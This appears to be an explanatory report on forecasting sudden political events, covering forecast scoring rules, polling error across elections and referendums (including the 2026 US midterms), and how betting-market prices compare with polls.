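# Combining polls, betting markets and expert models to forecast sudden political events

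## What is a discontinuous political shock, and how is a forecast of one scored?

Political forecasting means putting a probability on a political outcome before it happens. Newspapers, governments, traders and academics do it mostly for elections, because elections fall on known dates and end with a published count. But policy also changes between elections. In 2001 the US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and in 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement on one president's decision. Events like these are hard to forecast, and it is also hard to tell afterwards who forecast them well.

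A *discontinuous political shock* is an event that has few close precedents and after which policy shifts abruptly to a new state instead of changing gradually. A change of government can reverse a great deal of policy, but it has many precedents, so a forecaster can look up how often governments lose. Before the United Kingdom's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, forecasters had almost no precedents to look up.

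Routine elections are the easiest to forecast because they repeat under similar rules, pollsters have experience with them, and most produce only gradual drift. A one-off scheduled vote, such as a referendum, also has a fixed date and lets pollsters question the people who will decide, but it offers little or no history to learn from. An unscheduled event, such as a treaty exit or an emergency law, may have no date, electorate or history. Forecasters have to ask whether it will happen before some deadline, and they need resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the question ends as yes or no. If a president announces a withdrawal in March and the formal notice goes out in July, the criteria determine whether a forecast of withdrawal by the end of June was correct.

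Forecasters draw on four kinds of source:

- Polls ask a sample of people how they intend to vote. They record intentions on the day of the interview, and someone still has to turn them into a forecast.
- Betting markets, also called prediction markets, are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, describe the standard contract, which pays $1 if a named candidate wins and nothing otherwise. Traders read a price of 60 cents as roughly a 60% chance, though the price also depends on how much money stands behind each opinion.
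- Statistical models estimate a result from past patterns. A fundamentals model uses conditions such as the economy and incumbency without polls; other models add polls or rest mainly on them.
- Expert judges give probabilities from their own reading of the evidence. Some are subject specialists, and some are superforecasters, people picked for a proven record of accurate probability forecasts.

### Scoring a probability

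If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it left a 20% chance of that outcome. The usual first test is calibration: over many forecasts, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weak test alone. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

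The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over events, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark on evenly balanced questions.

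*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) splits the average Brier score into three parts. The first is the unavoidable uncertainty of the events, which depends only on how often they occur. The second, which MacKay calls reliability, is the calibration error, or the gap between each stated probability and how often the events then happened. The third, resolution, lowers the score when a forecaster sorts events into likelier and less likely groups. The rain forecaster above has no calibration error and no resolution.

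Because of the uncertainty part, scores on different sets of events are not comparable. If events of some kind happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always answers 10% averages 0.09 with no insight. Low scores are therefore easy to get on rare shocks, and they mean little without the score that the base rate (how often such events have happened in the past) would have earned on the same questions. The scale also varies. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a tournament that used a version running from 0 to 2, which sums the squared error over both "yes" and "no". On that scale the missed 80% forecast scores 1.28.

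The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. As the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, the logarithmic score rises without limit, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. *Scores FAQ*, from the public forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm, while Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

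Both scores are *proper*, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. Metaculus gives the example of a naive rule that awards the probability placed on the actual outcome, which is not proper. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% earns 0.72 on average, while one who dishonestly answers 5% earns 0.80.

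The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters more for shocks than for elections. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster gives it 5% while another gives it 1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.04² = 0.0016, even though the second forecaster understates the danger fivefold. If the event happens, their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. MacKay also describes a proper score meant for earthquake forecasters. The forecaster receives a regular payment, reduced in proportion to the stated probability, and pays a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over that probability if the earthquake comes. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the pay in quiet periods by a tenth and cuts the penalty from 13.8 to 2.3.

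Forecasters can also game questions with a deadline. A question such as "Will this treaty collapse before 2030?" can resolve early only as a yes. If the score averaged only the days the question was open, a forecaster could start near 100% and lower the forecast later. An early collapse would earn a good score, and without one, the later days would dilute the bad early scores. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the question's whole planned life and scoring each day after an early resolution as zero.

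### Why one miss refutes so little

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that if an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for every forecaster. Only the second term measures skill, and it is usually smaller. If the true probability is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and a rival who says 60% has an expected score of 0.20. But one time in five the event doesn't happen, and then the rival gets the better (lower) score, 0.36 against 0.64.

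If one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 50%, and it doesn't happen, that outcome was 2.5 times as likely under the 50% forecast (0.5 against 0.2). This is modest evidence in favour of the second forecaster. Had the first forecast been 99%, the ratio would be 50 to 1, which is strong evidence against the forecaster who made it.

Adding questions to a tournament helps separate skill from luck, but slowly. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. With 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in true accuracy. The best contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and so got similar scores, while a few of the many weaker ones made errors that happened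 to improve their scores. The model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous calls unrealistic, so the size of the effect in real tournaments is uncertain.

Detecting a small edge takes a very long record of predictions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI forecasting agents against market prices, calculates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect an edge of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market.

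### Short records and shared errors

*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. The expected success rate is 70% with a standard error of about 14 points, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with good calibration. American presidential elections are heavily forecast, but they come every four years, so it takes forty years to observe ten of them.

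Forecasters try to add to the record of scored forecasts in two ways. One is backtesting, which means running a present-day model on past elections with only the data available at the time. The election site FiftyPlusOne did this with its 2026 model for every federal election from 2012 to 2024, but that adds only a handful of election nights. The other is to count each presidential election as fifty-odd state contests. The problem is error correlation, the degree to which several sources or forecasts miss in the same direction at the same time. If pollsters fail to reach one kind of voter in Wisconsin, they probably fail to reach the same kind in Michigan.

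Crane and Strumpf, using trading data that the exchange Kalshi supplied, averaged daily Brier scores for the national race over the last weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a constant 58% on the winner scores about 0.18, so the gap means the markets gave Donald Trump a little under a 60% chance while the models stayed near 50%. Had Kamala Harris won, the same 58% on Trump would have scored 0.34, and the models would have ranked ahead of the markets. Kalshi also beat the models in each of the seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven on the same night.

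### How long it takes to tell presidential forecasters apart

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate how many elections must pass before a skilled forecaster has a 95% chance of holding a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. This is their simplest comparison, and it assumes that elections are independent and that the forecaster's chance of calling the winner never changes. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 6 elections, and one who is right 85% of the time needs 12. At 75%, which was FiveThirtyEight's rate over the four previous elections, it takes 24 elections, or 96 years. At 55%, it takes 559 elections.

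They then score probabilities instead of predicted winners. They set the true chance of a win at 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and assume that one forecaster knows it. By Brier score, this forecaster needs seven elections to pull reliably ahead of a rival who always says 50%, but 2,588 years to pull reliably ahead of one who always says 85%. The second comparison takes longer because the better forecaster leads only when the observed win rate is closer to 89% than to 85%, and estimating the rate that precisely takes about 650 elections.

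States do not rescue the exercise. Let N be the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single call and ρ the correlation between calls in the same election. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, fifty states give as much information as about 4.6 independent contests, and no number of states would give more than 5 contests' worth.

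For a more realistic test, Grimmer and colleagues assumed FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was true and used it to simulate 40,000 histories of 1,000 elections each, including the model's correlations between states. They then counted how many elections it took to reliably distinguish that model from four rivals.

| Rival forecast | By state-level Brier score | By squared error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
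| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, reused | 14 elections | 29 elections |
| The Cycle | 17 elections | 529 elections |
| The Economist | 21 elections | 302 elections |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 22 elections | 33 elections |

Even the fastest of these takes 56 years. The state column is also the less relevant one, since a forecaster can do better on the average state and worse on who becomes president. The simulation also assumes that politics stays the same for centuries, so telling forecasters apart in practice would take longer. The actual record broadly fits this. Poll-based forecasts of the national vote beat the average fundamentals model in 2008 and 2012 and lost to it in 2016 and 2020, and the average errors over the four elections were 0.9 and 1.0 points.

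The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that "decades to millennia" is an exaggeration. He objects that Grimmer and colleagues reduce each election to a win or a loss when they compare forecasters with the coin-flipper. Forecasters also predict margins, and a model that predicted the lopsided results of 1984 and 1996 gave better evidence of skill than two correct guesses of the winner would. Grimmer and colleagues responded that an 85%-accurate forecaster starting in 1980 would still need until 2028 to outdo the coin, but this repeats the binary count Gelman objected to. Gelman's argument is stronger, though he concedes the larger point that accuracy can rule out extreme forecasts, such as the 99% that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016, but can't rank the reasonable ones.

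His remedy also works for referendums, because they produce a vote share. It doesn't work for a treaty exit or an emergency law, which has only a yes-or-no outcome and no margin to measure. The pessimistic arithmetic therefore applies almost in full to unscheduled shocks. An 80% forecast that a treaty will collapse gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't, and neither score is good evidence of how skilled the forecaster or method is.

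A forecasting method is easier to judge than a single forecast, because it can be tested on hundreds of questions across unrelated countries and subjects, where errors are less likely to be correlated. This assumes that skill on those questions carries over to rare political shocks. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting sports or congressional races carries over even to presidential elections, and a shock with few precedents differs from ordinary questions more than a presidential election does.

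## How far off are polls before elections and referendums?

Polls have a longer track record than any other forecasting source, because every election produces a count to compare them with. In the last week before a national election, the polling average typically misses a party's share of the vote by about 2 points. The error on the lead is larger because, in a two-party race, any point wrongly given to one party is taken from the other. An average that puts a party 2 points too high therefore overstates its lead by 4. Referendum polls are much less consistent. In recent votes, their errors have ranged from less than 2 points to more than 20.

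### Where the error comes from

Sampling error is the best understood part of polling error. If a pollster interviews n people at random and a share p of them back a candidate, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 800 people and an even split, this comes to 1.8 points. Pollsters multiply it by 1.96 to get the margin of error, here plus or minus 3.5 points, a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. Interviewing more people reduces sampling error but does little to reduce the other errors.

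Polls can also be wrong because of who answers. In the United States, the average response rate to surveys fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, so small differences in willingness to respond can greatly affect the result. If a race is tied, and 10% of one candidate's supporters answer the pollster while 9% of the other's do, the poll will show 52.6% to 47.4%, a false lead of about 5 points. Calling ten times as many people won't remove this error.

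Pollsters try to correct this by weighting, which means counting respondents from under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on age, sex, race and often past vote. This works only if, within each group, the people who answered vote like those who didn't. Weighting also makes results noisier. According to Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, the standard error for some leading polls should be about 30% larger than the usual formula gives, but many polling firms ignore the weights when they compute the margin of error.

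Pollsters also have to guess who will vote. They use a likely-voter model, a rule that keeps, drops or down-weights respondents according to how certain they are to vote, whether they voted before, or both. Many firms use similar rules, so unexpected turnout skews most polls in the same direction.

Finally, people can change their minds after the interview. In ordinary elections, this seems to cause little of the error by the end of the campaign. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tracked the error of 7,040 American state polls over the last 100 days of campaigns and found little difference between polls taken a month before the vote and polls taken a week before. If late decisions caused most of the error, the error should have kept falling as election day approached.

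### The long-run record

*Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, by Jennings and Wlezien, is the widest study of polling accuracy, covering more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged the polls for each day and compared each party's figure with its share of the vote. The average error per party was close to 4 points about 200 days before an election, about 3 points at 50 days, and just under 2 on the eve of the vote.

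Jennings and Wlezien found an average error of 2.1 points in polls from the final week before 220 elections in 32 countries. Sampling explains only part of that error. In the 16 countries where they knew the sample sizes, random sampling alone would have produced an error of 0.7 points, but the actual error was 1.8.

In legislative elections, polls were off by an average of 2.3 points for parties with more than 20% of the vote and 1.3 points for smaller parties, so they are least accurate, in points, for the parties that compete for power. Errors were also smaller under proportional representation (1.6 points) than in systems where each district elects one member (2.3 points). Jennings and Wlezien attribute this difference to party loyalty, which influences votes more under proportional systems.

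Polling errors show no sign of growing over time. The average error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 points after 2000. In eleven countries with regular polling since 1977, it fell by about 0.8 points over forty years. Even the 2015 and 2016 elections that gave polling a bad name had fairly ordinary errors. Across eleven elections from 2015 to 2017, the error for the main parties averaged 2.6 points, against 2.3 for large parties before then. British polls in 2015 put the Conservatives at 33.2% and they won 37.8%, a large miss but not unheard of. Such misses became famous because the races were close enough for an ordinary error to make the polls point to the wrong winner.

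An average over countries doesn't show how the errors in one election relate to each other, and forecasters need to know this before they pool polls. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They described each poll with a simple model. The poll's result y varies around an expected value p, with variance

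p(1 − p)/n + τ².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and τ² is any extra scatter, for instance from differences between polling firms. The expected value can also be wrong. On the log-odds scale, where a share p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), it equals the true vote share plus an error common to all polls of that race, which may drift during the campaign. Having several polls for each race made it possible to estimate the common error and the scatter separately.

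| Office | Typical error of one poll | Expected from sampling alone | Results inside the 95% margin | Average error shared by all polls of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President (by state) | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

These errors are in one candidate's share of the two-party vote, so the errors in the lead are twice as large. Across all the races, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins of error imply. The errors showed no lasting bias towards either party, so a forecaster in 2014 could not have corrected them by adding a few points to one side.

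Averaging polls doesn't remove the error they share. If the errors follow a normal curve, a shared error that averages 2.1 points regardless of direction has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The remaining scatter between Senate polls is then also about 2.6 points. One poll has a typical error of 3.7 points, an average of ten has 2.7, and an average of a hundred has 2.6. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few polls, and adding more makes the average look more precise without bringing it much closer to the result.

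Polling errors are also correlated between races. When polls in a US state overstated the Republican candidate for senator, they also tended to overstate the Republican candidates for governor (a correlation of 0.45) and president (0.50). In Britain, too, polls of the same election tend to be similarly accurate. *A Moving Target?*, a study of 794 campaign polls from the country's 21 post-war general elections, found that a substantial part of the variation in polling error lies between elections.

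### The 2026 midterms

Polls before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 correctly pointed to a Democratic win but understated its size. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compared results with polling averages from the last three weeks in races with at least 95% of votes counted. Democrats' margins against Republicans were 3.5 points better than the averages, while the typical miss since 1998, in either direction, is 2.8 points. The Democrat did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

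The misses in some states were far larger. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares final polling averages with the count on the day after the vote. In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat led by 2.6 points in the polls and by 12.1 in the count. In two races, the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead. The Republican governor of Texas led by 2.3 points and lost by 7.1, and the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina led by 2.6 and lost by 4.4. Votes counted later may have changed these figures slightly.

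Democrats also won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates races, had called toss-ups. If the races had been independent coin flips, the chance of a sweep would have been 1 in 64. A sweep is much less surprising when polls tend to miss in the same direction across races.

People who study polls disagree about how large the year's polling error was. Morris ranks it fourth since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Political Wire's *The Polls Missed the Blue Tsunami* (2026) quotes the pollster Lakshya Jain, who considers it worse than 2016 and comparable to 2020. They disagree partly because they use different measures. Polls of individual races missed by a little over 3 points on average, while polls asking which party people would support for the House had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and Morris projected a final lead of about 14.

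The dispute over the cause matters more, because it affects how far anyone can correct the next set of polls. Morris blames likely-voter models, especially those that relied most on whether people had voted before. The evidence comes from Morris's own polls, which weighted a sample of all adults to match the 2024 presidential result, a Trump win of 1.5 points. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Kamala Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted in 2026, found that they had backed Harris by about 5 points. The "definite" voters in Morris's September and October polls also favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result. So the polls seem to have sampled the right people, and the models then removed or down-weighted too many of them.

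Some other explanations are harder to square with the numbers:

- Democrats may have been less willing to answer polls, the reverse of the usual account of 2016 and 2020. But Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that Democratic supporters were more likely to take pre-election surveys. Morris's comparison also found the expected balance of past Trump and Harris voters.
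- Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats may have avoided pollsters. Weighting by past vote would not fix that. Morris checked and found that 9% of the Trump voters who were sure to vote planned to back a Democrat, against 7% in the Voter Poll, so switchers were not missing.
- Voters may have moved late. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos raised this possibility before the election. A large late swing is unlikely, given that the "definite" voters already favoured Democrats by 15 points in September and October.

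The strongest rival explanation is that pollsters overcorrected. After underrating Trump in three presidential elections, many began weighting by party or past vote. The Axios journalist Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, cites a Pew analysis that nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024, and asks whether this change caused the new miss. This explanation overlaps with Morris's more than it conflicts with it. Weighting a sample of all adults to the 2024 result is fairly safe, because people who then stay at home can drop out of the sample. But weighting the expected voters to that result assumes that the 2024 electorate will return, and in 2026 it didn't.

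Differences between pollsters fit both accounts better than they fit a late swing, which would have affected all pollsters surveying at about the same time. In the six toss-up Senate races, Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, found an average error of 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll and 7.15 for Emerson. The comparison is rough, since Emerson polled only four of the six races. Morris's evidence is also limited, because the Voter Poll is itself a survey and could share a blind spot with Morris's polls. Still, the likely-voter explanation has the most direct support.

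### Why referendums are harder to poll

Jennings and Wlezien left referendum polls out of their study, so their 2-point figure doesn't apply to referendums, where there is good reason to expect larger errors.

Referendum pollsters usually have no earlier vote on the same question to weight by. They can use the last general election instead, but people's votes in it may be a poor guide to their views on a constitutional clause or a peace treaty, especially when parties are split on the issue or all support the same side. Weak party cues also leave opinion less settled. Many people know months before an election which party they will support, but they may learn what a referendum proposal means only in the last few weeks, and pollsters have to decide how to treat a large group of undecided people.

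Polls can also misjudge turnout. Likely-voter models use past elections to estimate who will vote, but an unusual ballot question can bring out people who seldom vote or keep regular voters at home. Turnout changes of this kind caused the polling misses of 2026, even though it was an ordinary midterm.

The table sets polls taken shortly before five recent referendum votes beside the results. Poll figures leave out undecided voters.

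| Vote | Late polls | Result | Miss on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta 2026, remaining in Canada | about 73.5% Remain | about 75% Remain | 1 to 2 points |
| Australia 2023, an Indigenous advisory body | roughly 40% Yes | 39.9% Yes | a few points at most |
| Colombia 2016, peace deal with the FARC rebels | 60% Yes or more | 49.8% Yes | 10 points or more |
| Ireland 2024, definition of the family | well over half Yes | 32.3% Yes | at least 18 points |
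| Ireland 2024, wording on care in the home | well over half Yes | 26.1% Yes | at least 24 points |

The good polls came from votes where turnout was easy to predict or voters had already settled their opinions. In Australia voting is compulsory and about nine in ten people took part, so pollsters hardly needed a turnout model. Voters had also had more than a year to make up their minds. In Alberta the question concerned a country that people already had firm feelings about, and Remain was so far ahead that a ten-point error would not have changed the winner.

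Colombia and Ireland lacked both conditions. Fewer than 38% of Colombians voted, and a hurricane kept people at home on the Caribbean coast, where support for the deal was strong. Turnout in Ireland was about 44%. All the main Irish government and opposition parties called for a Yes vote, but the wording was technical, and a large share of voters were still undecided when polled.

A referendum can also be too close for any realistic poll to call. Iceland voted in 2026 on reopening talks to join the European Union, and No won with about 52.5%. A 2.5-point error on that share would have erased the 5-point lead.

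### Does opinion swing back to the status quo?

Many forecasters expect voters to shift towards the status quo as a referendum approaches. One plausible reason is that the side that wants change has to defend a specific proposal, while its opponents can unite people who dislike it for different and even contradictory reasons. Voters who are still unsure on the day may also decide that keeping the current arrangement is less risky.

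Polls before several referendums showed more support for change than the vote did. In Quebec in 1995, most of the last polls had independence narrowly ahead, but it lost with 49.4%. In Scotland in 2014, final polls put No at about 52 or 53%, and it won with 55.3%. In Ireland in 2015, late polls had Yes to same-sex marriage at about 70% of decided voters, and it won with 62%. In Australia, support for an Indigenous advisory body fell from above 60% in 2022 to 40% at the 2023 vote.

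Polls don't always understate support for the status quo. When Ireland voted in 2018 on lifting its constitutional ban on abortion, a late poll had Yes at about 58% of decided voters, and Yes won with 66%. The United Kingdom's 2016 vote to leave the European Union also went against the status quo. Alberta's result was 1 or 2 points better for Remain than the polls, which is too small a gap to count as evidence. Colombia is hard to classify because the government and the rebels had already stopped fighting, so voters could reasonably disagree about whether Yes or No would keep things as they were.

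Comparing a final poll with the result also cannot show why they differ. The poll may have been accurate, with voters moving to No in the last days. Or opinion may not have changed, and the poll was wrong because No supporters were less willing to answer or Yes supporters were less likely to vote. Telling these explanations apart requires interviewing the same people before and after the vote. Australia is the clearest case of real movement, since successive polls recorded the decline in Yes support over many months and the last ones were about right. Unlike a last-minute swing, that decline was already visible in the final polls.

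A sensible forecaster would therefore expect a shift of perhaps a few points towards the status quo, but be quite uncertain about its size and direction. The shift matters most when a poll is taken months before the vote and the question is new to the public.

### Turning a lead into a probability

The usual way to turn a poll lead into a probability is to assume that the error on the lead follows a normal curve centred on zero. If the lead is L and the standard deviation of its error is s, the chance that the leader wins is

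P = Φ(L/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. With a 4-point lead and a standard deviation of 6 points, L/s is 0.67 and the chance is about 75%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, L/s is 0.4 and the chance is about 66%.

| Lead in the polls | Chance of winning, error of 6 points | Chance of winning, error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 63% | 58% |
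| 4 points | 75% | 66% |
| 8 points | 91% | 79% |
| 12 points | 98% | 88% |
| 20 points | over 99.9% | 98% |

An s of 6 points suits a well-polled Senate race. By the arithmetic above, the average of ten polls is typically off by 2.7 points on one candidate's share and 5.5 on the lead. The published margin of error gives a much smaller figure. Treating ten polls of 800 people as one perfect sample of 8,000 gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the lead, which would make a candidate 4 points ahead look practically certain to win. Most of the overconfidence in poll-based forecasts comes from choosing s this way.

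By this formula, the upsets of 2026 were less surprising than they seemed on election night. A 2.3-point Republican polling lead in the race for governor of Texas gives the Democrat about a 35% chance of winning. The 9.4-point polling error was more unusual, but with a standard deviation of 6 points, errors at least that large in either direction should occur in about 12% of races.

For referendums, the value of 10 is a judgement, because nobody can estimate it well from a handful of votes, several of which are famous because the polls failed. With that value, a poll that matched Iceland's result exactly would have given No only a 69% chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a swing to the status quo can subtract it from the lead of the side that wants change. If that side is 4 points ahead and the forecaster expects its lead to shrink by 3, its chance of winning falls from 66% to 54%.

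The normal curve is least reliable for large leads, where a surprise does the most damage. In Colombia, a 20-point lead for Yes and a standard deviation of 10 points give No a chance of about 2%. Polls before the Irish vote on care overstated the lead by at least 48 points. Under the same curve, an error that large in that direction has a chance of less than one in a million, so it's much more likely that the curve is wrong.

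One fix is to combine two curves, one for ordinary votes and one for votes where the polls fail badly. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of referendums have a standard deviation of 8 points and 15% have one of 30. A 4-point lead then gives a 67% chance of winning, almost the same as before. With a 20-point lead, the chance of an upset roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.3%, and a miss as large as the Irish one becomes about a one-in-120 event.

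## Do betting markets know more than polls?

To turn a poll lead into a probability, someone has to judge how wrong the polls might be. Traders on a betting market make that judgement with their own money, and they can also use other information, such as early turnout figures or private polls, so prices should do at least as well as polls. Prices have beaten raw polls, especially months before a vote, but much of that advantage disappears once forecasters correct the polls for familiar patterns. In 2026 traders were badly wrong twice, once in agreement with the polls and once against them.

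### From price to probability

If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so the trader buys and pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 60% bet the other way and push it down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, which is not quite the traders' average opinion.

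In a simple case that the economist Charles Manski worked out in 2006, every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it. If the price is p, the share s of traders who think the event is more likely than p buy "yes" contracts at p each, and the others buy "no" contracts at 1 − p. The numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts must be equal, so s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), which gives s = p. A price of 60 cents then means only that 60% of the traders put the chance above 60%. The average belief among all traders could be as low as 36%, if the "yes" buyers put the chance barely above 60% and the others put it at zero, or as high as 84%, if the "yes" buyers are certain and the others put the chance barely below 60%.

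Real traders usually stake less when they see only a small edge, which brings the price closer to their average belief. Crane and Strumpf use a model in which the price equals the average belief weighted by the money behind it. Even then, one trader with $1 million counts as much as a thousand traders with $1,000 each.

Fees also distort prices. If an exchange keeps 5% of every withdrawal, a contract certain to pay $1 is worth only 95 cents to a trader who wants to cash out. Crane and Strumpf cite an analysis of the 2020 election in which a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's model would have profited on the exchange PredictIt only by buying near-certain contracts. Fees and limits on stakes had held those contracts below $1, so the profit doesn't show whether the model or the market forecast better.

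Long waits also distort market prices. Unless the exchange pays interest, money staked on something two years away earns nothing until then. If a trader could get 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 97% chance of paying $1 in two years is worth about 90 cents today. The wait can also keep long shots overpriced. Suppose an event cannot happen but its contract trades at 5 cents. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns $1 after two years, a gain of about 5%, while a savings account would have paid about 8%, so nobody has a reason to correct the price. For questions with distant deadlines, a price of a few cents is therefore weak evidence that the event has any real chance.

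Gamblers also overpay for long shots when there is no wait. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an early study of more than 20,000 horse races, in which bettors overrated the horses least likely to win and underrated the favourites. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds this pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges for political contracts, and shows that it grows with the time left before the event. The study measures the pattern with a slope that links the log odds of the price to the log odds of what happened. A slope of 1 means the prices are right on average, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%.

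For political contracts, the slopes ranged from 0.93 to 1.83 depending on the time left. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. At a slope of 1.74, events priced at 70 cents happen about 81% of the time. Political favourites have tended to win more often than their prices implied, and the gap was larger for large trades.

### The dispute over the Iowa markets

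The longest-running argument about markets and polls concerns the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that the University of Iowa has run since 1988, where each person may invest up to $500. Besides contracts on the winner, it offers vote-share contracts, which pay in proportion to a party's share of the vote. A price of 52 cents is therefore a forecast of 52%, and researchers can compare it directly with a poll. According to the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices*, the presidential vote-share market has missed by an average of 1.13 points.

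*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the betting market's forecasts at the same times. In 74% of cases, the market's forecast of the split between the two main parties was closer to the result than the poll's. More than 100 days before the vote, the market did significantly better than the polls in all five elections.

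Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, objected that market prices and polls measure different things. A price is a forecast of election day, while a poll records preferences on the day of the interview. Early leads usually shrink, so a forecast based on a poll has to allow for that. According to the Midas Oracle blog post *Polls over prediction markets?*, Erikson and Wlezien estimated the shrinkage from polls going back to 1952 and discounted polls from the Iowa market era accordingly.

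Correcting early polls for the way leads usually shrink can change whether they beat the market. In an invented example, a candidate leads by 12 points in spring polls, the market implies a lead of 4, and the candidate wins by 6. The raw poll missed by 6 points and the market by 2. But if spring leads have typically halved by election day, the corrected poll forecasts a lead of 6, which matches the result.

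After the correction, polls beat vote-share prices, and win probabilities calculated from polls beat winner-contract prices. Erikson and Wlezien concluded that traders saw more uncertainty ahead than the polls justified and so overestimated how much campaigns change votes. This agrees with the later finding that political prices are too close to 50%.

*Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) examined the betting markets that operated before opinion polls existed. Prices predicted presidential elections far better then than they did after scientific polling began, when they did not improve on forecasts made from polls alone. A natural reading is that bettors in 1900 collected scattered local knowledge that nobody else was combining, while later bettors mostly relied on the polls.

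The economist Justin Wolfers replied on Andrew Gelman's blog (2008) that the case against markets was based on about four elections. State polls and state markets for 2004 and 2008 would cover around 100 contests, and Wolfers expected markets to beat even corrected polls in those. He and Erikson made a friendly bet on whether they would.

In *Forecasting Elections*, the economist David Rothschild (2009) then compared polls and market prices from the 2008 elections more fairly by correcting both for their known biases. The corrected prices gave more accurate probabilities than the corrected polls early in the campaign and in uncertain races.

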